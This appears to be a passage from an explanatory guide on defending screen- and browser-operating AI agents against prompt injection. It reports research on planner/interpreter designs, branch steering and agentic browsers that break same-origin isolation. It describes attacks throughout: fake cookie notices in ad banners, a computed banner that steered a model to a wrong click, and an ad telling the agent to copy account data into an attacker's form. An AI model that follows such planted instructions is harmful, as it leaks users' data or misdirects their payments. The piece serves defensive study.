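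Comparing the screenshot with the page structure can expose an attacker who controls only one of them. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tested this with fake cookie notices inside advertising banners. In a standard Google banner, the screenshot shows a cookie notice but the page structure labels the area "Advertisement". A model that compared the two flagged six of ten such attacks. It also raised false alarms on four of 17 harmless tasks, each attempted up to five times, once because it mistook a spreadsheet cell for a malicious overlay.

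The comparison fails with banners whose code the advertiser supplies, because the attacker can replace the "Advertisement" label with one for a cookie notice. It would also miss a false account number on a web invoice, because the number would match. On the 17 tasks, the comparison used 5.4 million input tokens, more than twice as many as all the screen reading used.

For tasks that stay inside web pages, Anthropic recommends its separate browser tool, which reads and acts on the page itself. OpenAI offers a similar one. These tools make it easier to write narrow permissions. In OpenAI's example of an agent creating a visitor's badge, the driver lets the agent only type "Mira" in the name field and then click "Create badge". The bookkeeper's developer could use the same method to permit only the account number from the supplier's record. With a screenshot agent, the program would first have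 to work out which field the text will go into.

OpenAI's Decisions feature is narrower still. The program lists every permitted action in full, and the model only picks one. This would suit a choice between "pay", "hold" and "send to a person", with the recipient and amount already filled in from the accounts.

For GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI recommends code execution, in which the model writes a script that operates the browser or desktop. The only advantage OpenAI mentions is that one call can combine actions, loops and conditions. A script can also refer to web controls by name if it uses a browser library such as Playwright, though one that uses PyAutoGUI still clicks on screen positions. But a deceived model can do more damage with a script than with a click, and a person can't easily judge a script before approving it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a routine-looking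 request to run a setup file, where approval covered whatever code the file contained. OpenAI relies on the developer's environment to enforce limits on what a script can do.

### Plans written before the agent sees the screen

Another way to limit what a deceived model can do is to decide on the agent's steps before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. Earlier systems did this for agents that work with text, and Foerster and colleagues adapted the idea to screens. One model, the planner, sees only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task. A second model looks at the screen but can only answer questions written into the program, such as where the amount field is or whether a cookie notice is visible. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and uses the answers to choose between branches the planner has already written.

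For the bookkeeper's invoice, the program might open the form, close a cookie notice if there is one, read the amount and account number, fill in the fields and click "Pay". An instruction on the invoice to email the company's bank details would have no effect, even if neither model recognised the attack, because the program contains no step for sending email.

The planner can't see the screen, so its programs have to cover many situations that never arise. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that didn't run. Some tasks don't fit the design. If the bookkeeper asks an agent to answer the morning's emails, the steps depend on what the emails say, and the planner isn't allowed to read them.

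Foerster and colleagues report that their system keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks on the older OSWorld test, with at most 15 steps per task. The protected system solved 62 of these in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The best-of-five figure is relevant only if someone can tell which attempt worked and the task is safe to repeat, unlike paying an invoice.

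The paper's claim that protection improves a small model by up to 19% has the same weakness, because it compares three attempts with protection to one without. With one attempt each, UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 51 of 339 tasks with protection and 60 without it. Even so, an agent whose planner never sees the screen solved almost as many.

The system's success depended most on the quality of the planner. Given up to five attempts at each of 17 tasks, it solved 12 with GPT-5 as the planner and 4 with the weakest of the nine planners tested. The newest of these models date from late 2025, so current ones may well fail fewer tasks.

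The agent that planned only in advance used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A variant that called the planner again at every step, without showing it the screen, used 29.6 times as many and solved about the same number of tasks as the agent that planned only in advance.

An attacker can still influence the second model's answers, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Most plans for web tasks include a step that closes cookie notices, so a fake notice in a banner can get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. In another demonstration, they computed a banner whose pixels made UI-TARS click on a particular drug instead of a database of natural products and give a plausible reason. That attack got past both a comparison with the page structure and a second model that checked the screenshot.

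Foerster and colleagues argue that stealing money is harder, because the plan must already include a payment and the attacker has to falsify at least two answers, such as the positions of the recipient field and the button. This is less reassuring for a bookkeeper, because the plan for paying an invoice already fills in the form and clicks "Pay", so one false account number on the invoice is enough to misdirect the money. The original text-based system could attach rules to data, for example to block emails to unauthorised recipients. Foerster and colleagues left such rules out because the position of a click doesn't reveal its effect. The named actions of a browser tool might make such rules practical again.

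### Browsers that leave site isolation to the agent

An ordinary browser's same-origin policy stops one website from reading another, even when both are on the same screen, so an advertisement can't read the bank page around it. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes each website as a separate trust zone that this policy should keep isolated. But an AI agent inside the browser may be able to read several sites at once and type what it finds on one into another.

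In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without its Agent Mode, which lets it operate pages.

| Browser | Reads embedded content from other sites | Reads hidden page elements | Reads masked passwords | Types into pages for the user |
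|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Yes | No | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | If logged in | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |

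The password column shows a drawback of reading a page's code, which can contain a password that a screenshot would show only as dots.

Suppose the bookkeeper's accounting website shows an advertisement, and the bookkeeper asks the browser to summarize the page. The advertisement contains instructions to include the whole page in the summary and type the summary into a form in the advertisement. The browser would never let the advertisement's code read the accounts. But if the agent can read both the accounts and the advertisement, and follows the instructions, it copies the accounts into the form, which automatically sends them to the attacker.

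Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this kind of theft on Atlas in Agent Mode, in both directions between the outer page and the embedded one. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the access the attack requires, but they refused the simple instructions in the test. The researchers didn't try more sophisticated ones. In these browsers, the separation between sites depends on whether the agent resists prompt injection.

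OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. That describes the demonstration fairly but doesn't address the concern that nothing else would stop the theft once an injection worked. Anthropic does have one limit of this kind. It blocks Claude for Chrome from sensitive sites such as banks, which would also prevent the bookkeeper's agent from paying invoices.

Some harm doesn't require a planted instruction. Comet combined facts from pages the user had visited earlier, so, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out, a false bank phone number from a phishing page could resurface in a later answer. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that existing agentic browsers often violated the same-origin policy even without an attack.

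Firefox AI Mode was the least risky browser in the study and also the most limited, according to the University of Washington. It gives the model only the text of the main page, and only after the user asks for a summary. Microsoft partly funded the study. Its browser, Edge, didn't read embedded content, but it was the only browser that freely read other sites' open tabs. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now. The products change quickly, though, and Gemini gained the ability to type into pages during the study.

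Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which enforces the same-origin policy in the open-source agentic browser BrowserOS, and they report that it slows the browser only slightly. Any such rule needs exceptions, because the bookkeeper's agent has to carry an account number from the supplier's website to the bank. Someone has to permit that transfer while blocking transfers from the bank to other sites, and the rule still wouldn't stop the agent from carrying a wrong account number.
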